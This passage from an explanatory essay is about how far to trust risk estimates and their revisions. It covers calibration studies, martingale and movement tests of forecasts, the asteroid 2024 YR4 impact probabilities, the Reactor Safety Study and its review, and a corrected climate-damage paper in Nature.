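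The energy data also show that forecasters can become more accurate without becoming better calibrated. Projections made in 1987 were closer to the truth than those made in 1983, but their ranges were narrower too, so misses that were large relative to the range were about as common. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, found the same pattern in repeated measurements of how long a free neutron survives. The errors shrank over the years, but the errors divided by the stated uncertainty did not. He also reports leaving out 144 of 544 energy projections, each of which missed by more than 100 standard deviations. A miss that large reflects an absurdly narrow range as much as a bad forecast, but leaving out more than a quarter of the projections makes the forecasters look better than the full record would.

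*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016), the largest study of this kind, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each measured at least five times. Bailey took every pair of measurements of the same quantity and divided their difference by their combined uncertainty. The table gives the share of pairs that disagreed by more than two, five and ten standard deviations. In "laboratory comparisons", several laboratories measure the same thing without knowing the expected answer.

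| Field | More than 2 | More than 5 | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Laboratory comparisons | 35% | 12% | 4.2% |
| Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% | Practically never |

The typical width of the ranges was about right in most fields, but extreme misses were more common than a normal distribution predicts and followed a Student's t curve instead. In a normal distribution, misses of more than three standard deviations happen once in 370 cases and misses of more than six once in 500 million. On the t curves that fit most of these data, doubling the distance only cuts the chance to between a quarter and a tenth of what it was. Removing measurements made before 2000 left most of the results much the same, so old, careless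 work does not explain the extreme misses. Bailey thinks the true rates of such misses may be higher still, because physicists' results agree better with others published at about the same time, which suggests that expectations or shared methods influence them.

Many risk models also rely on expert judgement, which has a similar record. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that when researchers asked subject experts and lay people for ranges that should contain the truth 98% of the time, 20% to 45% of the true values typically fell outside for both groups. They also report that weather forecasters give well-calibrated probabilities, helped by large numbers of similar forecasts and quick feedback, and that doctors do reasonably well at estimating patients' chances of survival. People who model rare disasters get almost no feedback on their main estimate, so they are better compared with the overconfident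 groups.

### Widening the range from past errors

Shlyakhter proposed correcting a new estimate for the overconfidence found in old ones. An analyst collects past estimates from the field with their stated uncertainties, calculates how many standard deviations each one missed by, and finds the curve that best fits the misses. The analyst then uses that curve to set a wider range for the new estimate.

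To derive his curves, he defines t as the true standard deviation divided by the stated one. It equals 1 when analysts judge their uncertainty perfectly and is larger when they are overconfident. Nobody knows t for a particular estimate, so he gives it a distribution, the upper half of a bell curve that peaks at t = 1. The number u sets how wide that distribution is. Hammitt and Shlyakhter loosely interpret u as the ratio of unsuspected errors to those the analysts allowed for. If u is zero, his curve is the normal distribution.

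The chance of a miss of at least x standard deviations is then an average over all values of t:

S(x) = ∫₁^∞ f(t) × erfc(x / (t√2)) dt, where f(t) = √(2/π) × (1/u) × exp(−(t − 1)² / (2u²)).

Here erfc, the complementary error function, gives the chance that a normal variable with standard deviation t lands at least x from its centre in either direction. For u of at least 1 and x of at least 3, a good approximation is

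S(x) ≈ exp(−x / (0.7u + 0.6)).

In Shlyakhter's data, u was about 1 for physical and environmental measurements and about 3 for population and energy projections. For the chemical plant, x is 3.5. The approximation therefore gives exp(−3.5 / 1.3), or about 7%, when u is 1, and exp(−3.5 / 2.7), or about 27%, when u is 3.

| Assumed overconfidence | Chance of a revision at least as large as thirtyfold | 95% range for the original estimate |
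|---|---|---|
| None (u = 0) | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 68,000 to 1 in 1,500 |
| As in measurements (u = 1) | 1 in 14 | 1 in 410,000 to 1 in 240 |
| As in projections (u = 3) | About 1 in 4 | 1 in 27 million to about 1 in 4 |

Users of such estimates should expect fairly frequent revisions of a size that seemed to have only a 1-in-2,000 chance. Bailey's results support the middle row. In medical research and in particle and nuclear physics, 7% to 8% of pairs disagreed by more than three standard deviations and 2% to 3% by more than five, so we would expect about 5% to disagree by more than 3.5.

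The approximation works less well for the largest errors. With u at 1, fewer than 0.5 pairs in 1,000 should differ by more than ten standard deviations, but in those three fields between 3 and 9 did. Shlyakhter excluded errors that large when he fitted his curve. Bailey attributes the heavy tails to the fact that measurements come from complex systems of people, hardware and software, and such systems tend to fail in this way. The teams that build risk models are also complex systems of this kind.

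Applying the method to small probabilities requires the further assumption that analysts are as overconfident about ratios as about ordinary quantities. Shlyakhter made this assumption in a worked example on the cancer risk to children from benzene in soil. It is plausible, but his data don't test it.

### Can past errors stand in for future ones?

The method works only if future errors resemble past ones, and a field can change. In every edition of its main outlook from 1998 to 2017, the US Energy Information Administration projected that the United States would remain a net importer of natural gas through 2017. The country became a net exporter that year. An analyst who had fitted a curve to energy forecasts from the 1980s would have had no gas boom in the data. Widening ranges by the usual amount can also overcorrect. Bailey found much lighter tails than usual when six leading national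 laboratories compared standards of mass, length and other physical quantities. But the same laboratories' chemical measurements had tails as heavy as anyone's, so a good reputation is not enough to justify skipping the correction.

Past errors do include surprises of the same general kind. Forecasters in the 1980s also failed to foresee changes in prices, technology and law, and their record shows how often such surprises happen, though not which will come next. Publishing a range without widening it also relies on an assumption, that this team has avoided the overconfidence found in particle physics, soil chemistry, medicine and demography. The assumption that future errors will resemble past ones is weaker, and therefore safer.

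Choosing the record is harder because past estimates of rare disasters can't be checked against known outcomes. Analysts have to use a record from smaller failures that the same model predicts or from fields with similar inputs. A model built mainly on tested equipment might justify a u near 1. One that depends on how managers behave or how fast a technology spreads looks more like the projections, for which u is about 3. In the example, using 3 instead of 1 raises the chance of the revision from 1 in 14 to about 1 in 4, and the analyst should publish both results.

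Shlyakhter accepted that a standard allowance for overconfidence ignores the particulars of each study. He therefore wanted analysts to finish the ordinary uncertainty analysis first and state the allowance separately, so that a reader could remove it. He also thought the experts who made the estimate should in many cases include the allowance themselves. Separate reporting still matters in those cases, because a user who widens a range that the experts have already widened will count the same overconfidence twice.

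### Can anyone use such a wide range?

A range from 1 in 27 million to about 1 in 4 is too wide to help decide how thick to build a wall. Physicists have also argued about whether an evaluation of uncertainty should favour safety or precision, and *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2019) presents contrasting answers.

Often, though, a decision depends only on whether the risk could exceed some limit. If the plant's regulator tolerates up to 1 in 100 a year, the plant passes on both the original range and the range for u = 1. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, the plant passes on the original range but fails on the range for u = 1, and the regulator learns that approval depends on the analysts' confidence in themselves. Only the range for u = 3 is too wide to show whether the plant meets either limit. Narrowing it would make the decision easier but wouldn't give the regulator better grounds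 for it. In that case, the regulator would do better to ask for physical safeguards that work at any plausible accident rate.

Wide ranges also help people decide whether to pay for more research. Hammitt and Shlyakhter give an example with two options. One always pays nothing. The other pays 1 minus an unknown quantity, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between −s and s. If an analyst believes that s is 1, the second option appears never to lose money, so learning the quantity could not change the choice and seems worth nothing. If s is really 3, the second option can lose up to 2, and learning the quantity would be worth a third of a unit on average, so the overconfident analyst turns down a useful study. When payoffs are not proportional to the unknown quantity, overconfidence can instead make research look more valuable than it is. But expected risk is often roughly proportional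 to the quantities analysts are unsure of, such as a chemical's toxicity, and in those cases ranges that are too narrow make research look less valuable than it is.

### Revisions inside and outside the range

A revision that falls inside the stated range is no reason to trust the model less, because the analysts had told their readers to expect something like it. It supports the range slightly, and more so if the range was narrow, since a range from 1 in 27 million to 1 in 4 would contain almost any revision. The model may still have faults, because other changes can offset a large correction, as happened with NASA's estimate for meteoroids and orbital debris.

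When a revision falls well outside the stated range, and neither the definition nor the hazard has changed, the first thing to suspect is that the range was too narrow. For the chemical plant, a revision of thirtyfold or more is about 140 times as likely if the analysts were as overconfident as physicists have been (u = 1) as it is if their range was right. A reader should therefore also widen the ranges on the same team's other estimates, particularly those that share inputs with the revised one. A range that was too narrow is not enough reason to reject the whole method. The Lewis review, for example, found that the Reactor Safety Study had understated its uncertainty but did not reject the study's method.

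Because overconfidence is so common, an estimate can miss its stated range badly and still be typical of its field. The harsher reading of the Wiggins range puts Weatherwax's figure 6.4 standard deviations away. About 9% of estimates would miss by that much if they were as overconfident as the population and energy projections, but fewer than 1% would if they were only as overconfident as physical measurements. The projections are the fairer comparison because the Wiggins estimate relied on engineering judgement about a vehicle that had barely flown. By that standard, the estimate was poor but not extraordinary. A revision that falls outside even the range widened to allow for overconfidence is much stronger evidence against the particular model, because the model has then done worse than a field already known to be overconfident.

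The error may also be in the new estimate. In 1996 Germany's national metrology institute measured the strength of gravity and got a result 50 standard deviations from the accepted value. According to Bailey, it took eight years to find the cause, which was a plausible but mistaken assumption about part of the institute's apparatus. Anyone who adopted the new figure in the meantime would have made their estimate worse.

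## Reading a series of revisions

Suppose a team raises a risk estimate by 2 percentage points every month for a year. Each rise may stay well inside the stated range, but after the first few, a reader could have predicted the rest. A forecaster who made full use of the evidence would not produce such a pattern.

### Why sound revisions average to zero

If an engineer puts the chance that the hypothetical dam will overtop this decade at 10%, but expects next month's survey to raise it to 15% on average, she already has grounds for 15% and should report that now. Today's probability should therefore equal the average of the probabilities she might report later, weighted by how likely each one is. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

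The proof takes two lines. Let X be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so that the probability of the event is the expected value of X. Write E₀ for an expected value given what the forecaster knows today, E₁ for one given what she will know tomorrow, and p₀ and p₁ for the two probabilities. Then

E₀[p₁] = E₀[E₁[X]]

= E₀[X] = p₀.

The second line uses the law of iterated expectations: averaging over everything she might learn gives back what she already expects.

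For example, suppose the survey has a 20% chance of finding the spillway partly blocked, which would raise the engineer's estimate to 40%. Otherwise she will lower it to 2.5%. The average of her possible new estimates, weighted by their chances, is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5%, or 10%. She can predict that the estimate will probably fall, since the chance of that is 80%. But one rise of 30 points balances four falls of 7.5 points, so the expected change is zero.

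The weights in this average are the forecaster's own probabilities. If her model gives the wrong probabilities, her actual revisions can drift, so drift is evidence against the model.

### Median dates can drift

The martingale property holds for the probability of a fixed event, such as a failure by the end of 2033, but not necessarily for a median date. Suppose a machine part has a 10% chance of failing in each year it survives, starting with 2027. The median year of failure is 2033. If the part survives 2027, the median moves one year later, to 2034. If it fails in 2027, the date moves six years earlier, to 2027. The expected change is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6, or 0.3 years later, even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

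The mean date has no such drift. It starts at 2036 and moves one year later if the part survives (a 90% chance) or nine years earlier if it fails (a 10% chance), so the expected change is zero. But a forecaster who thinks the event may never happen has no finite mean date, so a better check is the probability of failure by a fixed date. The chance of failure by the end of 2033 starts at 52%, then falls to 47% if the part survives 2027 or rises to 100% if it fails, and the weighted average is still 52%. Forecasts of AI progress are often given as median dates, and these need to be converted to probabilities by a fixed date before anyone can treat their drift as a bias.

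### Revisions that keep moving the same way

The economist William Nordhaus turned the property into a test. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls forecasts weakly efficient if their revisions are uncorrelated with past revisions. The test needs repeated forecasts of one fixed event. *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, for example, uses a survey that asked fund managers each month to predict inflation for the same date, from two years ahead down to one month. The analyst then fits the equation

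revision now = a + λ × previous revision + error.

For efficient forecasts, λ is zero. If λ is 0.4, a rise of 5 points tends to be followed by one of 2 points, then one of 0.8, and so on. The forecaster could have made the total change of about 8.3 points at once.

Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices for correlation between successive revisions, and found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 cases. If the forecasts had been efficient, about half the correlations should have been negative. Repeated small moves in one direction therefore suggest that a forecaster is responding to news too slowly. A team may discount each new result until another confirms it, or spread an embarrassing change over several reports. In both cases, the latest figure probably doesn't yet reflect all the evidence, and a reader can reasonably expect it to move further in the same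 direction.

Average forecasts drift more than individual forecasts do. Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014), in *Information Rigidities*, studied 188,639 forecasts of economic growth in 36 countries. For average forecasts close to the end of the target year, λ was 0.37 in advanced economies and 0.41 in emerging ones. It was substantially lower for individual forecasts.

An average forecast can drift even when each forecaster revises only once. Suppose that 100 forecasters expect growth of 3%, that news arrives justifying 1%, and that each quarter half of those still at 3% move to 1%. The average falls to 2%, then 1.5%, then 1.25%, although each forecaster who changes does so by the right amount. Dovern and colleagues found that individuals actually update often, so they favour a different explanation, in which everyone sees imperfect information and revises only part of the way. Bordalo,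 Gennaioli and colleagues (2018), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual forecasters typically over-react to their own news while the consensus under-reacts. A drifting panel average is therefore weak evidence against any one member's model, and it is better to test the individual series.

A single run of revisions in one direction can also occur when every estimate was correct. In an example from the economists Augenblick and Rabin, a politician will win an election only by avoiding gaffes until polling day. Suppose three weeks remain, each with a 50% chance of a gaffe. The politician's chance of winning starts at 1 in 8 and doubles after each clean week, to 1 in 4, 1 in 2 and then certainty. These rises are correct because a gaffe in any week would have cut the chance to zero. An analyst who studied only winners would conclude that forecasters were too slow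 to raise their estimates, so a fair test has to include the series that ended in a fall. When there are few series, Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, recommends pooling them across events to make the test more powerful.

### Revisions that swing too much

A forecaster can also change her estimate too much. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) test for this by comparing movement with the fall in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability, p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. If a forecaster uses evidence correctly, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

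The result follows from the martingale property. For a single revision from p to q,

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The left side is movement minus the fall in uncertainty. On the right, the forecaster knows 2p − 1 before the revision, and p − q averages zero, so their product averages zero. Adding up the revisions extends the result to a whole series. Uncertainty is zero once everyone knows the outcome, so the total movement expected at the start is p(1 − p), where p is the first probability.

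Tossing two fair coins in turn illustrates the result. The chance that both land heads starts at 25%. Half the time, the first coin lands tails and the chance drops to zero, a squared movement of 0.0625. Otherwise, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total squared movement of 0.3125. The average is 0.1875, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

Now take a forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance and then changes her estimate four times:

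| Revision | Squared change | Uncertainty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 40% | 0.0900 | 0.2400 |
| 40% to 15% | 0.0625 | 0.1275 |
| 15% to 50% | 0.1225 | 0.2500 |
| 50% to 20% | 0.0900 | 0.1600 |
| Total movement | 0.3650 | |

Her uncertainty began at 0.09, so she should have expected a total movement of 0.09 by the time the outcome was known. The movement so far is already four times that, and her uncertainty has risen by 0.07.

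This path is a warning, but it doesn't prove that she is misusing evidence. Movement can't be negative, so a sound forecaster whose movement averages 0.09 will reach 0.365 at most a quarter of the time, which could still be fairly often. Rejecting soundness at the usual 5% level from one path that starts at 10% takes a movement of 1.8 by the same argument, or 1.64 by a tighter version.

These limits hold even for the most misleading pattern of evidence possible. For forecasts that start at 50%, the tighter limit is 2.69, but when Augenblick and Rabin simulated a steady flow of moderately informative signals, only about 5% of paths moved more than 0.65. The path in the table may therefore be much rarer than one in four, but nobody can tell how rare without knowing what kind of evidence the forecaster was receiving.

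Many paths can support a conclusion because the excess movement of sound forecasters averages out to zero. Augenblick and Rabin's main test is whether the average differs from zero by more than chance would explain. As a rule of thumb, they want a total movement of at least 3 across the data. Nine independent paths like the one in the table would have a total movement of 3.3, and their average excess would be nearly five standard errors above zero. The paths have to be independent because nine estimates that all swung in response to the same report are closer to one path than to nine.

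In the 2019 version of their paper, they applied the test to three sets of real forecasts:

| Forecasts | Number of probabilities | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers on 291 geopolitical events | 593,218 | 1.20 |
| Algorithm for baseball games | 926,083 | 0.931 |
| Betting market on sports | 7,422,530 | 1.046 |

The volunteers revised their estimates 20% too much. Those who revised too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half, so the excess looks like a personal trait. The market came closest to the theory, and removing very small trades brought its ratio down to 1.012.

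The baseball algorithm's estimates moved 7% too little. It estimates each team's chance of winning from the results of similar situations in earlier games, so its predictions can suffer if the game has changed since. Augenblick and Rabin note that the algorithm can still be well calibrated. In a more extreme case, a forecaster who uses only the latest evidence can be well calibrated at every date even though their estimates move far too much. Checking the series of revisions can therefore expose faults that a calibration test misses.

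The movement test also has limits. It accepts any revision from 50%, so a forecaster who always moved from 50% to 75% would pass. Random error in the reported figures also creates false movement. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) shows that this noise alone can make a rational AI agent appear to over-react. If each figure has an independent error with a standard deviation of σ, the errors add about 2σ² of movement per revision. With a σ of 5 percentage points, this comes to 0.02 over four revisions, too little to explain the path in the table.

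How to read a revision also depends on the strength of the evidence behind it. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses the same relationship between movement and uncertainty, and finds that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If risk analysts do the same, they will revise too much after minor news and too little after a major discovery. Even a large revision that follows strong evidence may then be too small.

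### How new data raised an asteroid's risk before removing it

The method behind the impact estimates for asteroid 2024 YR4 was sound, although they climbed for weeks and then collapsed, which might look like both a drift and an over-reaction. On 29 January 2025, when the estimate was 1.2%, ESA (2025) had already told readers that an asteroid's impact probability often rises at first before quickly dropping to zero. ESA's figure peaked at 2.8% on 18 February, the day NASA's reached 3.1%.

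The asteroid's possible positions on 22 December 2032 formed a long, thin region. Richard Binzel compares it to a strip of fettuccine with Earth underneath in Smithsonian Magazine's *Chance of asteroid strike in 2032 drops sharply after record setting rise*. The probability of impact is the fraction of the region that Earth occupies, so it rises as new observations shrink the region and drops to zero once the region no longer includes Earth.

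The Moon provides numbers for a worked example. The chance that 2024 YR4 would hit it rose from 0.8% to 1.7% in NASA's updates of February 2025, and later reached 4.3%. The calculations behind the later figure appear in de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*. On one axis of a plane through Earth, the predicted position was −269,000 km, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. A lunar impact required a position between −260,500 and −257,870 km. A normal distribution puts about 4.2% of its probability in that window, close to the published figure. If new data had narrowed the distribution without moving its centre, the chance would have changed as follows:

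| Standard deviation | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|
| 23,000 km | 4.2% |
| 11,500 km | 6.3% |
| 5,750 km | 4.3% |
| 2,875 km | 0.15% |
| 720 km | Practically zero |

The best estimate of the path misses the Moon in every row. Halving the uncertainty still raises the chance of impact by 50%, because it rules out a larger share of the distant misses than of the paths near the Moon.

A likely rise in the estimate can be announced in advance without contradicting the martingale property. In the earlier example, 10 of the 1,000 equally likely paths hit Earth. Suppose each night's data rule out a tenth of the paths. Nine times out of ten, the hits survive and the chance of impact rises from 1% to 1.11%, while one time in ten they are ruled out and the chance falls to zero. A rise is the most likely result of each night's observations, but the average stays at 1%.

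Long climbs are less common. If sound estimates start at 1.2%, at most 39% of them can ever reach 3.1%, because otherwise their average would exceed 1.2%. Asteroids whose estimates fall early attract little attention, so news coverage makes long climbs look more common than they are.

The impact probability of 2024 YR4 also moved little by Augenblick and Rabin's measure. NASA's figures rose from 1.2% to their peak and then fell to 0.004%. Their total squared movement was 0.0006, while uncertainty fell by 0.0118, about twenty times as much. Most sound series of estimates that start near 1% should look like this. They balance the rare ones in which the asteroid is on course to hit and the probability has to climb to 100%.

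The lunar risk ended in February 2026, when the James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again, by then far too faint for telescopes on the ground. De Wit and colleagues calculated that it will pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km, which rules out an impact. The new data made the prediction 32 times more precise. NASA (2026) attributed the change to this improved precision "rather than a shift in its orbital path."

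As with the Earth estimate, the fall to zero is only weak evidence for the method. The asteroid's position is a better test. In Webb's images, it was half a standard deviation from the position predicted from the earlier orbit. If the stated uncertainty was right, a difference at least that large should occur about 60% of the time. Three groups within the team analysed the images separately and got consistent positions.

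Press coverage gives some idea of how the changes reached the public. Scientific American's *‘City Killer’ Asteroid’s Earth Impact Risk Rises and Falls Again* (2025) needed an editor's note within hours of publication because new data had halved the record figure. While the figure was still climbing, ESA explained on its blog that the rise was an expected result of better knowledge and might continue. People often assume that a trend will continue. Readers who did so and missed ESA's explanation would have been most alarmed just before the risk disappeared, but news stories can't show how many reacted that way.

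## Deciding whether to keep, narrow or drop the method

After a damaging re-examination, the people responsible for an estimate can correct the number, widen its range, limit its uses, rebuild the model or withdraw the estimate. They often need to do more than one of these, because part of a study can be sound when another part isn't.

Correcting the number is enough when the fault is isolated and there is only one way to fix it. The invented dam's wall height was entered in feet by mistake, so the engineers need only convert it, rerun the model and publish the difference. Widening the range is better when reviewers find many weaknesses, some making the risk look too high and others too low, and nobody can tell which have the larger effect. The engineers can base the width on past errors in their field. If the faults affect only some of the model's outputs, the engineers can limit its use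 to the others. For example, the dam's total risk may be unreliable while the finding that the gates are more dangerous than the spillway still holds. If an assumption in the model's structure has failed, as the independence of the gates did, the engineers have to rebuild that part, and they need data to support the replacement. They should withdraw an estimate when the published data and calculation no longer support it, even if it may turn out to be close to the true value.

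Withdrawing an estimate is a smaller step than dropping the method that produced it. Dropping the method requires evidence that its faults would recur even if competent analysts used it, and something better to replace it. US nuclear regulators had already seen how bad the alternatives could be. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that in the 1960s a contractor with little operating data estimated the chance of a major accident at no more than 1 in 500 per reactor-year. Another estimate, which combined judgement with failure data, ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion. The regulatory staff concluded that the estimates were useless.

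### Rasmussen's method and figures

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, recruited Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to try again. Nearly 60 experts worked on his Reactor Safety Study, also called WASH-1400. It was the first PRA of its kind, and its main innovation was combining two types of diagram.

An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and branches each time a safety system either works or fails. A fault tree traces the failure of one system back to the faulty valves, pumps, power supplies and human mistakes that could cause it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the fault tree gives emergency cooling a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. The branch in which both happen occurs once in 100,000 years. Rasmussen's team added up the branches that ended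 in a melted core, then modelled how radioactive material would spread and whom it would harm.

The 1974 draft put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year, and the final report of 1975 put it at 1 in 20,000. These figures surprised even Rasmussen. In May 1973, before his team had done much fault-tree work, he had given the commission a rough estimate of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects. That estimate is not directly comparable, because a core can melt without seriously harming the public, but Wellock reports that regulators had long thought of a meltdown itself as a one-in-a-million event. The main dangers were small leaks, human error and failures with a common cause, which contributed more to the risk than the sudden rupture of a large vessel that regulators had designed against.

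A press release issued with the final report gave the public a more reassuring account, claiming that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities. It put the chance that a reactor accident would kill a person living near a plant at 1 in 5 billion per year. The executive summary was full of such comparisons, which originated with James Ramey, a commissioner who wanted the study to compare nuclear risks with those of cars and aeroplanes. Critics objected that the summary compared well-measured risks, such as air crashes, with highly uncertain calculations.

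### What the reviewers found

Congressman Morris Udall asked for a review of the study, partly because supporters of nuclear power had used it to help pass a law limiting the industry's liability for accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation in 1975, appointed seven people under the physicist Harold Lewis, including both supporters and critics of the study.

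In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) found the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more widely where data or expert knowledge were good enough. They were much more critical of how Rasmussen's team had applied it, because the data were often inadequate, some of the statistical methods were wrong, and outsiders could hardly trace a calculation through the team's report. They were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the team had concluded.

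The reviewers could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bands were too narrow. Rasmussen's team had made the risk look too high by choosing cautious values for many uncertain inputs and by giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as the staff of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had done. The team had also struggled to quantify failures with a common cause and may have missed some accident sequences altogether, which made the risk look too low. The reviewers could not measure these errors, so they did not know the net effect, but each error made the total less certain.

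One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, went further in a footnote. He doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be highly confident that the core-melt risk was far below the highest rate still consistent with the operating record.

EPRI, the research institute of the US electricity industry, agreed with most of the Lewis review but thought the study's numbers were probably pessimistic. It estimated that the mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12, and argued that any underestimate had to be smaller than a factor of four. But it also concluded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. Utilities had good reason to defend a reassuring study, so EPRI's agreement on that point strongly supports widening the range.

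### What the commission withdrew and what it kept

The NRC accepted the review's findings. In a statement that chairman Joseph Hendrie (1979) sent to Congress on 18 January 1979, the commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary. It also stopped regarding the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable, although nobody had shown it to be wrong. In the same statement, it supported wider use of PRA in regulation.

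The commission's detailed instructions to the staff followed the same division. The staff could send out the study only with the review attached. They could not make the study's probabilities the main basis of any regulatory decision, but they could use them to compare designs if they took the criticisms into account. The commission also told the staff to find out how far past decisions had relied on the study. A first survey, enclosed with a letter from an NRC lawyer, Stephen Lewis (1979), found many documents that mentioned the study but only a few in which it had played a substantive role in licensing. Three uses needed reconsideration, including one in which the staff had used the study's core-melt figure as a benchmark for a safety target for reactors that fail to shut down on demand.

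A month earlier, the NRC had been divided over whether even comparisons were safe, as the transcript in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on Use of WASH-1400 by NRC Staff* (1978) shows. Commissioner John Ahearne thought Harold Lewis had told them that the uncertainties were too great for either absolute or relative use. The official giving the briefing replied that the staff disagreed about what the reviewers meant, and that people seemed to read their existing views into the review.

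Ahearne's reading is too strict for designs that share their doubtful inputs. Suppose engineers know the risk of each of two designs only to within a factor of ten. The ratio of the two risks is then uncertain by a factor of

10^√(2 − 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the two errors on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the factor is about 26, so the comparison is worse than either total. If the same pump failure rates enter both calculations and ρ is 0.9, the factor is only 2.8. Two versions of one cooling system may therefore be comparable when neither total is reliable. The executive summary compared reactors with aeroplanes, which share almost no inputs, so those comparisons gained nothing from this effect.

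Days after the statement, guests on *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, disagreed about what the NRC had done. John Taylor of Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, said that the commission had not withdrawn its endorsement and would use the techniques more effectively. Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, said that it had repudiated the study's central findings. Taylor was right about the method, and Kendall was right about the overall risk estimate. Harold Lewis said that the review made the safety of nuclear power less clear but did not make nuclear power less safe than people had thought.

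### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had ranked small leaks and human error among the main sources of risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect that finding.

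The accident did much to restore the study's standing. Wellock credits the study with identifying weaknesses that led to the accident, and reports that the NRC applied its insights in later regulation. The study's analysis did not cover the instruments that misled the operators, but it identified the right class of accident before one happened, which is better evidence for the method than an explanation found afterwards.

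The same accident was also evidence against the core-melt figure. Even if each of the 72 US nuclear plants had run for twenty years by then, and most had not, they would have accumulated 1,440 reactor-years. The chance of a core melt in that time was at most about 7% at a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, compared with up to 51% at 1 in 2,000. A core melt was therefore at least seven times as likely at the higher rate. EPRI's most likely value was one-twelfth of 1 in 20,000, or 1 in 240,000, which made the chance at most 0.6%.

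A single accident can't establish a rate, but the one that revived interest in the study also made its estimate of total risk less credible. Regulators had good reason to trust the method more for finding weak points, but not for estimating total risk.

### The comparison with NUREG-1150

In 1990 the NRC published a successor, *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150). It covered five plants, including Surry and Peach Bottom, the two that Rasmussen's team had analysed. Where data were sparse, its analysts asked panels of experts for full probability distributions and carried these through the calculation. They also estimated in detail the risk from fires and earthquakes at Surry and Peach Bottom.

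For faults inside the plant, NUREG-1150 gave lower core-damage frequencies at both Surry and Peach Bottom than the Reactor Safety Study had. That fits EPRI's view that the old numbers were pessimistic. But the contributions from fires and earthquakes were similar in size to those from internal faults, so Lewis and colleagues were right to doubt that they were negligible.

The two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Core damage is a broader event than a core melt. The plants' equipment and procedures had also changed after Three Mile Island, so part of the fall may reflect a real reduction in risk. Without a run of the new model on the plants as they stood in 1975, the lower figures don't show that Rasmussen's were too high when he published them. But the revision shows that analysts could rebuild the model with wider uncertainties and hazards that the original had dismissed, and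 still get useful results.

### A modest correction that ended in retraction

The NRC kept using a study after it stopped trusting the study's main estimate. The journal *Nature* later had to deal with a paper whose published analysis was no longer valid, even though its authors said its main estimate had barely changed.

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. They used past data to estimate how temperature and rainfall affect economic growth in regions within countries, then projected those effects forward. They found that global income in mid-century would be 19% lower than without further climate change. Under high emissions, the loss in 2100 would be about 62%, three times previous estimates, according to the Daily Herald's *This climate study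 made a big error*. One reviewer found the results hard to believe because they seemed "unintuitively large", but later approved the paper.

Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang tested the result by removing one country at a time. Most countries made little difference, but without Uzbekistan, the loss by 2050 fell from 19% to 6%, and the loss in 2100 from 62% to 23%. The dataset had Uzbekistan's output falling by almost 90% in 2000, while World Bank figures for the past 40 years show no fall larger than 0.2%. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the figures for 1995–1999 were converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. The switch to a different source in 2000 created the false drop.

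Christof Schötz, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich and PIK, raised a separate problem. Regions near one another tend to have similar weather and economic booms and slumps, so a hundred of them provide less evidence than a hundred unrelated regions would. The paper had not properly accounted for this, so its range was too narrow.

In August 2025 the authors posted a revision. They corrected the Uzbek data and dropped growth rates that straddled two data sources. They also added a control for economic trends unrelated to climate, and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) gives the effect on the dollar figures:

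| | Original | Revised, before peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Median income loss by mid-century | 18.8% | 17.4% |
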